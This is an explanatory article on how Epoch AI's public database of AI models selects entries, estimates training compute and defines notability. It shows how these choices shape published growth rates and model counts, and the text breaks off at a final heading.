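# Databases of notable AI models: how models are selected and how selection changes measured growth

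## What the databases contain and where they came from

A database of AI models is a public table in which each row gives a trained model's name, developer, release date, size and, if it can be worked out, the amount of computation used to train it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps the best-known one. Most published figures on how fast AI training is growing come from that table or its predecessors, and so do many counts of models by country and by company.

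Nobody has a full list of trained AI models. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports over 3 million models on the company's sharing site, which includes only models that their makers chose to upload. Companies also train models that they never release. Epoch AI's database holds about 3,700 models, and Epoch AI describes it as "non-exhaustive". Every count and growth rate in this field therefore describes a chosen sample, and a different sample can give a different result.

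### Training compute and growth rates

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's conventions for counting FLOP. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones, although chips perform low-precision operations faster. The total includes both the main training run and any later fine-tuning.

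The worked example in Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, is Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Training takes about three times as many operations as simply running the model, because the computers must also work backwards through it to find the corrections. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

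6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that peak, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the first estimate. The two estimates can agree this closely only if the developer publishes the inputs to both calculations.

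The numbers cover an enormous range. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, whose dataset later became Epoch AI's, fitted a line that starts at about 30,000 FLOP in 1952, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). The largest training run among Epoch AI's listed findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, which is 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. On an ordinary chart every model but the last few would sit on the bottom axis. Researchers use a logarithmic scale instead, on which each equal step upwards multiplies compute by the same factor. Growth at a constant yearly factor then appears as a straight line, and analysts fit one through the points:

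log10(training compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year, and the growth rate is 10^b. A slope of 0.6 means 10^0.6, or about 4x per year. The doubling time expresses the same growth in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

For growth of 4x per year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 6 months. This matches the fact that two doublings in a year multiply compute by four.

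| Growth rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x per year | 0.30 | 12 months | about 1,000x |
| 4x per year | 0.60 | 6 months | about 1 million x |
| 5x per year | 0.70 | 5.2 months | about 10 million x |
| 10x per year | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10 billion x |

Doubling times can make a disagreement about growth rates look smaller than it is. Raising annual growth from 4x to 5x shortens the doubling time by less than a month, but it makes the total after ten years about nine times as large. That difference matters to anyone who extrapolates a fitted rate into the 2030s.

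A selected sample can still give the right growth rate. Sevilla and his co-authors point out that if a database leaves out cheap models to the same degree every year, adding them would lower the whole line (the a in the formula) without changing its slope. The measured growth rate can be wrong if the degree of omission changes over time, which they expected for older work because obscure papers from the 1970s are much harder to find than obscure papers from recent years.

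### From 15 systems to several thousand

The line of datasets that leads to Epoch AI's begins with *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition system to a 2017 Go-playing system. Amodei and Hernandez based the trend on 15 systems, picking results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published information to estimate that compute.

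They measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, the 2012 system, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. They estimated its training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by assuming the cards ran at a third of their peak speed, and at 0.0054 by counting the operations directly. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and they checked most figures with the researchers who had built the systems.

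The requirement that results use a lot of compute excluded some very important work from the trend. In an appendix, OpenAI listed recent results that had needed only modest amounts and were left out of the quantitative analysis. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. OpenAI put its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days and that of Google's 2016 neural translation system at 79, nearly 900 times as much. The 2018 trend therefore describes the well-known results that used the most compute. OpenAI presented it that way, but people who later quoted the number did not always keep the qualification.

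Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added ten older papers to the list in 2019, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network. They aimed only for estimates of the right order of magnitude for these, because many old papers omit details of the computers used. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the original set and argued that growth had stalled since 2018. The original set was so small that seven additions were enough to support a quite different conclusion.

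In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a dataset of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 onwards, about three times as many as any earlier dataset of this kind. They gathered the systems from literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers, suggestions from individuals and, with permission, parts of three other projects. The Akronomicon was a leaderboard of large models kept by the company LightOn. AI Tracker collected information on what modern models could do, and Computer Progress recorded performance and training compute on common benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). A system had to meet criteria for importance to count as a milestone, but the team used its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards because it was too early to apply those criteria. They warned that the dataset was biased "in a number of important ways".

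The present database grew directly out of that dataset, which Epoch AI kept adding to and for a time published as a database of "notable machine learning systems". In June 2024 Epoch AI opened a data hub with two separate collections, which it described as containing over 800 notable models and over 180 large-scale ones. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it expanded the documentation from only notable models to every model on record.

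Most of the increase in recorded models, from "over 800" in 2024 to about 3,700 in 2026, comes from counting a wider set. The number of notable models rose only from over 800 to 1,128.

Epoch AI's database also draws on older lists. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman credit about a dozen outside sources in which Epoch AI found one or more of its models. These include the Akronomicon, AI Tracker, a leaderboard of Chinese language models and OpenAI's original post. Some current entries are therefore in the database because someone else had already listed them under a different rule.

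### The present database

Epoch AI's database includes a model only if it is reliably documented, has a component that learns, and was actually trained. Epoch AI identifies three subsets of these models. Notable models meet at least one of several tests of importance, such as citations, cost or number of users. Frontier models were among the largest by training compute at release. Large-scale models used more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *Records*.

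| Group | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3,731 | 100% |
| With an estimate of training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Meeting at least one notability test | 1,128 | 30% |
| Possibly trained with at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 | 14% |
| Frontier | 138 | 4% |

The flag includes the word "possibly" because it also covers models that may have crossed the threshold but cannot be confirmed to have done so. The frontier count uses a top-5 rule, whereas Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview of the same documentation, defines the frontier as the top 10.

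The subsets overlap. Llama 2-70B, for example, meets four of the notability tests and has the flag for 10^23 FLOP, but its frontier field is blank, so it belongs to two of the three. When the notable and large-scale collections were separate, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* explained that large-scale models were also added to the notable collection if they met its criteria. The sizes of the three subsets add up to only 1,787, even with some models counted two or three times, so at least 1,944 models, more than half the database, are in none of them. Many of these were added during other Epoch AI research, such as work on AI for biology or on improvements in training methods. A trend fitted to "all models" therefore partly reflects which topics Epoch AI was studying.

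The database is also heavily weighted towards recent language models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, it had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

Some fields are much more complete than others. Nearly every entry has a developer and a country (98% each), and almost all have a date. Parameter counts are available for 64%, training compute for 38%, training time for 15% and training cost for 6%. A count of models by country can therefore use almost every entry, while a growth rate for training compute can use only 38% of them. Staff often add a model first and work out its compute later, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, so the most recent months are the least complete.

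Epoch AI's pages give different sizes for the database. The documentation's overview has "over two thousand" models, a summary of the institute's work has "3,200+", the database's main page has "over 3500", and the inclusion page has 3,545 as of 13 June 2026. The figure of 3,731 is undated, but it is consistent with Our World in Data, which downloaded the data on 26 November 2026 and puts the total at over 3,700. If the 3,731 figure is from about the same time, the database grew by 186 models in five and a half months, or slightly more than one a day, which is plausible because staff add entries almost daily. The lower figures appear to be out of date. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file every day, so anyone who needs an exact number can count its rows and give the download date.

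The mix of models in the database may also shift. Epoch AI (2026) plans to prioritize the leading developers in 2026, with "less intense focus" on everything else. If it does, smaller models from 2026 will be scarcer in the database than those from 2024, even if developers train just as many.

### Who uses the data

Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly survey of the field, and its section on notable models uses Epoch AI's notable subset. The *AI Index Report 2026* uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 to count models by country, sector and company, and to chart parameters, dataset sizes and training compute. Its widely quoted figures include 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 against 30 from China, and an industry share of over 90%. Stanford HAI cautions that the dataset is "not a census" and that yearly totals can differ between editions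 because Epoch AI keeps adding older models as well as new ones.

In the same report, Stanford HAI writes that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times per year since 2022. But this figure refers to the world's total stock of AI chips and doesn't directly measure the compute used to train a single model. The two can grow at different rates because companies also use chips to run finished models and can devote a larger or smaller share of their stock to one training run.

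Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, also plots training compute, parameters and training data over time for the notable subset. It adds its own distinction between compute figures that developers reported and those that Epoch AI estimated. It counts a figure as estimated if Epoch AI has not yet recorded a method.

Policy analysts mostly want the growth rates. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI lists citations by the International Energy Agency and in a Federal Reserve research note, along with testimonials from analysts at several think tanks. The list reflects the institute's reach fairly well, but it is weak evidence of how much this database is used, because the report also asks for donations and some of the people in the list were describing other products, such as Epoch AI's data on computing clusters.

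Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started from OpenAI's finding that compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They projected training costs forward at that pace and concluded that the growth could not last because of expense, chip supply and engineering difficulty. That doubling rate came from the 15 systems that Amodei and Hernandez had picked.

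## How models are found and what counts as one entry

Epoch AI looks for older models in the kinds of source used for the 2022 dataset, such as reviews, histories and highly cited papers, and also in textbooks and the bibliographies of notable papers. To find new models, it monitors news coverage, releases from the main laboratories and benchmark results. It also runs an automated weekly search for new releases through Google's search interface, and staff add models they find themselves.

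These methods find different kinds of models. Textbooks cover the few early systems that their writers still consider worth teaching, while news searches find recent models that developers and journalists have written about. Following bibliographies from one known model to another misses work that nobody cited.

Outsiders can also suggest models. In early 2024 they could use a public form, and Epoch AI offered payment for identifying missing systems, according to its *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for contributors. The database manager reviewed outside submissions before they entered the database. Reviewers checked that the values looked reasonable, for instance by comparing a model's compute with that of others from the same year, but they did not have to redo the contributor's calculations. An entry required only a name and a publication date, so a model could be included with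 no developer, size or compute figure. This probably explains some of the gaps in the data.

### The 2024 search for large-scale models

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe a much more systematic search, which aimed to find every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They relied heavily on leaderboards (public rankings of models by score), reasoning that researchers routinely test their models on benchmarks and that the models trained with the most compute tend to score best.

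| Source | What the team examined |
|---|---|
| Papers With Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and results | The top model on every benchmark with over 100 evaluations, and every model with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Hugging Face | Models with over 100 downloads and at least 1 billion parameters |
| Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Its leaderboard of language models and its table of large general-purpose models |
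| Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one | Every ranked model that had probably used at least 10^23 FLOP |
| Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Blog posts and press releases from the past few years, though not exhaustively |

The team also searched news and websites in 15 languages other than English.

The cut-off of 1 billion parameters was generous for language models. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^23 FLOP, so a large-scale language model below the cut-off would have been very unusual in 2024. The cut-off works less well for game-playing systems, which can use enormous amounts of compute to train fairly small networks. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, were both systems of this kind from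 2017.

The search produced 81 confirmed large-scale models and another 86 that might have crossed the threshold. Searches of the scholarly literature and of bibliographies found no large-scale model that the other search methods had missed, probably in part because many of these models had no scholarly paper to find. Rahman and colleagues found academic-style documentation for 53 of the 81 confirmed models and none for the other 28. Only 17 of the 53 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. This is good evidence that literature searches add little for recent large models, but it doesn't apply to small models from the 1980s, for which an old paper may be the only record.

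### The loss of Papers With Code

Papers With Code supplied two parts of that search. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), the original site launched in 2018, joined Facebook's AI group a year later and disappeared in mid-2025. The paper lists historical benchmark tables, task leaderboards and links to independent code among the losses, and describes the information as "not fully recoverable".

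Much of Papers with Code survives in the paperswithcode Archive, a Hugging Face collection of the site's public data files from the end of July 2025. The files include evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Someone could use them to check much of the 2024 search, but not to find out which model leads a benchmark today.

Hugging Face announced that it would continue the work of Papers With Code on its own platform, with narrower coverage. Papers With Code had accepted results for models hosted anywhere, and third parties could submit them. Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its own site and to work with its evaluation tools, according to López-Moreno and colleagues. This excludes private models, even one with the best published score.

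In May 2026 a Hugging Face engineer relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 evaluations after the first week, starting with the models supported by Hugging Face's software library. That total could supply at most 29 benchmarks under the 2024 rule of over 100 evaluations per benchmark. The site has presumably grown since. By November, Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, had called it the best-known leaderboard in machine learning.

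Others might rebuild the lost tables in a similar way to Ritzert's own project, which uses language models to extract results from papers on graph learning, a branch of machine learning for networks such as molecules or social ties. By mid-October 2026, it had extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers. It also found a few recent results missing from a leaderboard maintained by hand. Its coverage is limited because it needs a paper's source files from the preprint server arXiv, and only about 80% of papers from three leading conferences are there.

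Epoch AI's 2025 search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP covered recent laboratory releases, high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware. For language models from other developers, it looked for scores at least as good as the weakest among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, which it had already judged to be at or above the threshold. The search identified 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. This method could miss a high-compute model from a lesser-known developer if the model scored badly.

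The closure of Papers With Code probably matters more for finding smaller models that lead a specialised benchmark. Chatbot Arena and the common language tests do not help find the best system for tracking objects in video, for example, and not every such result gets a press release. Epoch AI still lists Papers With Code among its sources and does not mention the closure or a replacement.

### What a systematic search adds

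Epoch AI's list of biology models gives some idea of how many models the usual ways of finding them miss. In June 2025 the list had 368 models, 147 of them with compute estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. Staff had built it mainly from a literature review and expected some important models to be missing. The list included only models trained directly on biological data, such as protein sequences.

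The following year's project, described in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, searched academic databases and preprint servers with sets of keywords and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. A language model labeled each paper yes, no or maybe based on its title and abstract, then screened the full texts of those that remained. The team kept the maybes at the first stage because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an irrelevant one. They dropped about 165 papers that they would have had to buy individually.

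The new search found 1,196 models released since September 2024, more than three times as many as the earlier list, which had no starting date. The comparison is rough because the new search also included general-purpose language models and AI research assistants, but this difference in definitions seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Adding all 1,196 models to a database would change counts far more than the growth rate for training compute, because only a small subset have compute estimates. It could also reverse a finding about who builds models. Universities produced the vast majority of the 1,196, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable, using criteria specific to that project.

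### The three admission tests

Epoch AI includes a model found in a search only if it is reliably documented, has a component that learns, and was actually trained. This excludes programs that follow only hand-written rules, because nothing in them learns, and designs that were described but never trained.

Epoch AI illustrates what counts as an entry with two pieces of early work by Marvin Minsky. It includes SNARC, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, which was one of the first neural learning systems. SNARC has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch AI leaves out Minsky's thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*. The thesis is also historically significant, but it is entirely theoretical and contains no trained model.

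Epoch AI requires each model to be documented, preferably in a journal article, conference paper, preprint or technical report, but it also accepts an announcement or a news story. A commercial model can therefore be included even if its only documentation is a blog post that gives no training details.

Epoch AI also gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which used small models to study how performance changes with scale, as an example of what it rejects. Epoch AI rejects the paper because it was not highly cited, used little compute and did not attempt a state-of-the-art result. Those are reasons for not calling a model notable, but 2,603 of the 3,731 models now in the database have no notability test recorded either. The example probably dates from before July 2025, when the documentation still covered only notable models. Now, a model that passes the three admission tests (documentation,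 learning and training) is added if staff happen to have a reason to add it, such as a research project on its subject.

The selection criteria have also changed, so models added in different years were chosen under somewhat different rules. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues mainly chose models that had advanced the state of the art, and required this along with learning and experimental results. Epoch AI now treats advancing the state of the art as one of several ways a model can qualify as notable. The early-2024 guide listed completed mandatory fields as a condition of entry, but did not list actual training as a separate one.

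### One entry for a family of models

Developers often train one design in several sizes and release them together. Llama 2, for example, ranges from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Developers may also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training. Among these versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute, and may add others if they are notable in their own right.

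An invented family shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer releases five sizes of a language model and trains each of them on 2 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, their training compute is:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | No |
| 3 billion | 3.6 × 10^22 | No |
| 8 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | No |
| 30 billion | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
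| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

Epoch AI prefers to give a model family one entry, so a family with five sizes, two of them large-scale, normally counts as one model and one large-scale model. If each size had its own entry, the family would count as five models and two large-scale models. A country whose only developer released this family would then appear to have produced as many models as a country with five developers that each released one.

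The average changes too. The ordinary average of the five is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3.5 times lower than the largest. A straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale depends instead on the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 11 times lower than the largest.

If the same developer had released a single model a year earlier, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, its largest training run would have grown 4x. But with all five sizes in the database, the logarithmic average would be 0.37 times the earlier figure, and compute would appear to have fallen by almost two-thirds. Models from other developers reduce this effect but don't remove it. If the second year also included nine models from other developers, each trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, listing all five sizes instead of only the largest would still lower that year's logarithmic average by a factor of 2.3. The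 measured growth rate would be accurate only if developers released similar families every year.

The version trained with the most compute may not have the most parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as the 30-billion-parameter model in the table.

In early 2024, the database had a field for excluding models from statistical analysis. According to Epoch AI, staff typically used it for the smaller members of a family, so that one architecture would not be over-represented. The current list of fields has no such column, so anyone who downloads all the models and wants one data point per family has to find and remove the smaller versions.

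Fine-tuned models, which are made by training an existing model further, need even more care because Epoch AI's figure for total training compute includes the compute used to train the original model. Llama 3.1-405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a separate entry for a fine-tuned copy would show at least that much, however brief the extra training. A few dozen such entries would look like a few dozen of the largest training runs in the world. Epoch AI avoids this in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP by not counting variants and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B separately.

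That rule works only if the developer has disclosed what a model was built on. The same list has separate rows for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they share a base model, the list counts one large training run more than once.

The wider database does contain fine-tuned models. Epoch AI records the original model for 709 of the 3,731 entries (19%), so analysts can filter them out. Dividing total compute by training time is misleading for these entries, because the recorded time leaves out the original model's training. The share was similar in the 2026 biology search, at 253 of 1,196 models (21%), and 58 of those were based on ESM-2, a family of protein models.

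Products and experiments do not get separate entries. Rahman and colleagues note that the chat service YouChat and the writing service Rytr had no model of their own and relied on access to GPT. Developers often train a model several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but they seldom report how much compute this took. Sevilla and colleagues recorded only the final training run, so their figures understate the compute used to develop a model.

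### Delays and uneven coverage

Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases, such as GPT-4, within days, though it says elsewhere that major models may take two weeks. Less prominent models can take months. When staff add an older model, they list it under its original release date, which changes the figures for earlier years. If they know only the year, they enter 1 July, and if they know only the month and year, they enter the 15th of that month.

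Epoch AI may add a model's compute estimate after adding the model. It updates citation counts automatically at the start of each month for papers in the Semantic Scholar index, and staff enter the counts for other papers by hand.

Adding prominent models first can make recent growth look too fast. Suppose a year will eventually have 10 prominent models at 10^25 FLOP and 40 lesser ones at 10^23. The geometric mean of their compute is 10^23.4 FLOP. If staff have so far added all the prominent models but only 10 of the lesser ones, the mean is 10^24, or 4x higher. An analyst could mistake this difference for an extra year of growth at the usual pace. Missing compute estimates can lower the mean instead if they are mostly for prominent models. Late additions have less effect on an analysis of only the largest models, because those models are added soonest.

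The search is also more thorough for some periods and subjects than for others. The following figures are from Epoch AI, as of 13 June 2026. Each yearly average is the number of entries divided by the number of years, assuming the first entries date from 1950.

| Period and domain | Models | Average per year | Epoch AI's description of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010, all domains | 215 | about 4 | Quite sparse |
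| 2010 to 2018, language | 131 | about 16 | Fair, but less thorough |
| 2010 to 2018, vision | 152 | about 19 | Fair, but less thorough |
| Since 2018, language | 1,801 | about 210 | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest |
| Since 2018, vision | 536 | about 63 | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest |

Between the two later periods, the yearly number of language models rises about 13-fold and the number of vision models about threefold. Much of the rise in language models must be real, since far more organisations train them than in 2012. But the counts alone can't distinguish real growth from the effect of a more thorough search. Epoch AI expects coverage to be worse in more specialised domains, such as audio generation, so comparisons between domains would have to allow for that.

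Coverage before 2010 is particularly thin for models outside deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Staff took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews rather than searching sources systematically. A growth rate for those decades is therefore based on fewer than four models a year, even before excluding those with no compute estimate.

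## The tests that make a model notable

Epoch AI marks about 30% of the models in its database as notable. According to its *Downloads*, Epoch AI recommends this subset for data analysis, so the tests for notability affect many of the trends that other people publish. The full database also includes models that fail every test, but analysts who follow the recommendation leave them out.

A model has to pass only one of six tests. In the version that Epoch AI had in place by June 2026, it needs one of the following:

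- over 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance on a level with the other tests;
- notability at least as great as any of these, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

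### Citations

Staff can settle the citation test with one number, the paper's citation count. Epoch AI took its counts from Google Scholar until the service stopped allowing automated queries, then switched to Semantic Scholar. Staff still use Google Scholar for the counts they enter by hand. The two services cover different sets of documents, so whether a paper with close to 5,000 citations passes can depend on which service supplied the count.

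Models that were cheap to train can qualify through citations if other researchers built on them. The original transformer used too little compute to pass any sensible cost test, but its paper has far more than 5,000 citations.

Citations are counted per paper, though, and one paper can describe several models. Epoch AI records 16,911 citations for Llama 2-70B, but the same paper introduced the smaller Llama 2 models. If each size had its own entry, all of them would pass the citation test with the same count, including any that hardly anyone used. Researchers also cite papers for a dataset, a training method or a result they disagree with, and we learn little about the model from those citations.

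Only 1,484 entries, or 40%, have a citation count. A commercial model without a paper usually has to qualify some other way, and so do most new models, because citations take years to build up.

### Training cost

Epoch AI's cost figure covers the energy for a training run and the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up. It leaves out salaries. The threshold is the larger of two amounts:

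cost threshold = max($1 million, 0.01 × cost of the most expensive model to date)

The two amounts are equal when the most expensive model costs $100 million. Above that, the 1% rule sets the threshold, which rises with every new cost record.

| Most expensive model to date | 1% of its cost | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
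| $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $490 million | $4.9 million | $4.9 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

The $490 million in the table is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to roughly $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation gives the same total by adding the chips' loss in value to the price of electricity. This supports the price assumptions somewhat, but both calculations use the same number of chip-hours. That number is based largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up since Grok 3. If the true cost were half as much, and no other model had cost more, the threshold would be about $2.5 million. An error in one estimate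 can therefore change which other models count as notable.

The 1% rule has probably applied to new models for some time. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost in Epoch AI's data month by month. By July 2026 that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times its level when GPT-4 was released in 2023. If Grok 4 was still the most expensive model, GPT-4 cost around $50 million. One percent of that is about $500,000, so the $1 million floor would still apply to models from early 2023.

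That assumes staff compare each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release. "To date" could also mean the date on which staff check the entry, and the difference matters for Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI gives it the tag for training cost and puts that cost at $1,102,561, which is above the $1 million floor but far below a threshold of $4.9 million. The tag suggests that staff use the release date, although they may not have rechecked older entries. Comparing models at release seems the better reading, since otherwise expensive older models would lose their tags whenever a company set a new record.

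Llama 2-70B is also only 10% above the threshold. Epoch AI rates entries by how uncertain their figures are, and even its best rating, "confident", allows an error of up to a factor of 3. The error for Llama 2-70B is probably smaller because Meta published the chip-hours. For a less well-documented model near the threshold, whether it qualifies could easily depend on which estimate staff used.

A model can pass the cost test even if it leads no benchmark and few people cite or use it, as might happen with a large language model that a company trained for its own staff. Large-scale models don't all pass, though. At Llama 2-70B's cost per operation, $1 million paid for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model at the large-scale threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have cost only about $140,000.

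The main weakness of the cost test is missing data. Only 225 entries (6%) have a cost estimate, and even if all of them were notable, they would make up only a fifth of the notable models. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars can still fail the test if its developer publishes too little to estimate the cost. A rising threshold also excludes cheaper recent models, which can make measured growth look faster.

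### Monthly users

Epoch AI doesn't specify what evidence it requires to show that a model has over one million monthly active users. The database's documented fields include citations and cost but not user numbers, so any supporting figure has to be in the free-text notes. An analyst can filter for models tagged as meeting this test, but can't sort them by number of users or try a threshold of 10 million.

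This test is most useful for commercial models whose developers publish no paper and few technical details. A company may keep a model's size and training compute secret while advertising how many people use it.

User counts are hard to assign to a model because companies mostly count the users of a product. A chat service with 10 million users might send most questions to a small model and only the hardest to a large one. It isn't obvious whether both models have 10 million users, or how many the large one has. Companies can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

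Users are hard to count when anyone can download a model. Llama 2-70B has the tag for significant use, but people can run it on their own computers, so nobody, including Meta, has a complete count of its users. The tag may well be right, but staff must have inferred it from other evidence.

The test can also miss models with enormous numbers of users. A system that ranks posts for hundreds of millions of people would pass easily, but its owner may never name it or announce it as a model.

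### The state of the art

Epoch AI counts a model as state of the art if the evidence suggests that no other model at the time was better at "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is the top result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has at least 100 citations;
- it has at least 10 submissions in total, from at least three research groups;
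- a reputable peer-reviewed venue has published a paper in which the benchmark is a key result.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. A benchmark needs only 10 submissions, whereas Rahman and colleagues, in their 2024 search, took the top model from every benchmark on Papers With Code with over 100 evaluations. A benchmark with a peer-reviewed paper needs no outside submissions. Suppose a research group publishes a benchmark for recognising bird calls in a good conference paper, tests its own model against two older ones, and wins. The benchmark is recognised on the day of publication, and the group's model leads it. Staff could still use their own judgement to reject the model on the grounds that the task wasn't of genuine interest.

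The conditions are easy so that the database can include the best models in specialised fields, which may be cheap to train and have few citations because few people work on the same problem. Without this test, a list of notable models from the past two or three years would be mostly expensive language models and popular products.

Epoch AI doesn't require a model to beat the previous record by a minimum margin or hold the record for a minimum time. Two models that each led a benchmark for a week would both qualify. The number of notable models therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks staff follow. If they follow 20 and each has two new record-holders a year, up to 40 models a year can qualify. With 60 benchmarks the maximum is 120, even if AI is improving no faster. This makes the number of notable models per year a poor measure of progress.

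Staff also have to know the best result at the time a model came out, which may have been years earlier. The historical tables on Papers With Code helped with this, and their loss makes the test harder to apply to specialised models released since the archive's last copy in July 2025.

When no benchmark shows that a leading model is ahead of its field, Epoch AI may accept a comparison on another kind of database, a high-quality study of users' preferences, or a demonstration of what the model can do. Its example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind, which was compared with other forecasting models on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark. Epoch AI considers this comparison convincing. The exception seems reasonable, since forecasters have good records of past weather to check predictions against, and it would be odd to leave out a leading model because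 nobody had made those records into a formal benchmark.

### Historical significance

Many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than other techniques of their day. Epoch AI can still mark such a model as notable if it was a significant advance in the history of AI. The evidence can be citations in papers on later notable models, discussion in reviews or textbooks, or another source that clearly identifies the model as influential. SNARC, Minsky's learning machine from the early 1950s, qualifies this way. It can't qualify through citations or benchmark results, because it has no paper and there were no benchmarks for it at the time.

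This evidence is partly circular. An early model can become notable because a later notable model cites it, and the later model may have qualified in the same way. Staff who work backwards from today's neural networks are more likely to find the predecessors of those networks than rival methods that looked just as promising but led to few later models, even if those rivals were important at the time.

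Epoch AI also applies the historical significance test to recent models. Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, has the tag, probably because many developers built on Meta's downloadable models, though textbook writers have had little time to judge its lasting influence.

### Staff discretion

The last test is for models that are equally notable for reasons the other tests don't cover. Epoch AI gives the example of a model on the Pareto frontier of cost-efficiency for an important task, meaning no other model performs the task better without costing more.

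Suppose the best model for a task scores 90% and costs $10 per thousand questions, while another scores 88% and costs $1. The second model is on the frontier because anyone who wants a better score has to pay more. A model that scores 85% for $2 is not on the frontier, since the 88% model is both better and cheaper. A cheap model on the frontier could matter a great deal to people who need to answer millions of questions, but it is less likely to pass the cost test and may never be the outright best at anything.

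Epoch AI's database has a field that records which tests each model passed. Its documentation lists only five possible values: highly cited, large training cost, significant use, state of the art, and historical significance. None of these identifies models that staff included at their discretion. Staff may file such models under the nearest value or explain them in the notes, but either way an analyst can't use the field to filter them out.

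### Five real cases

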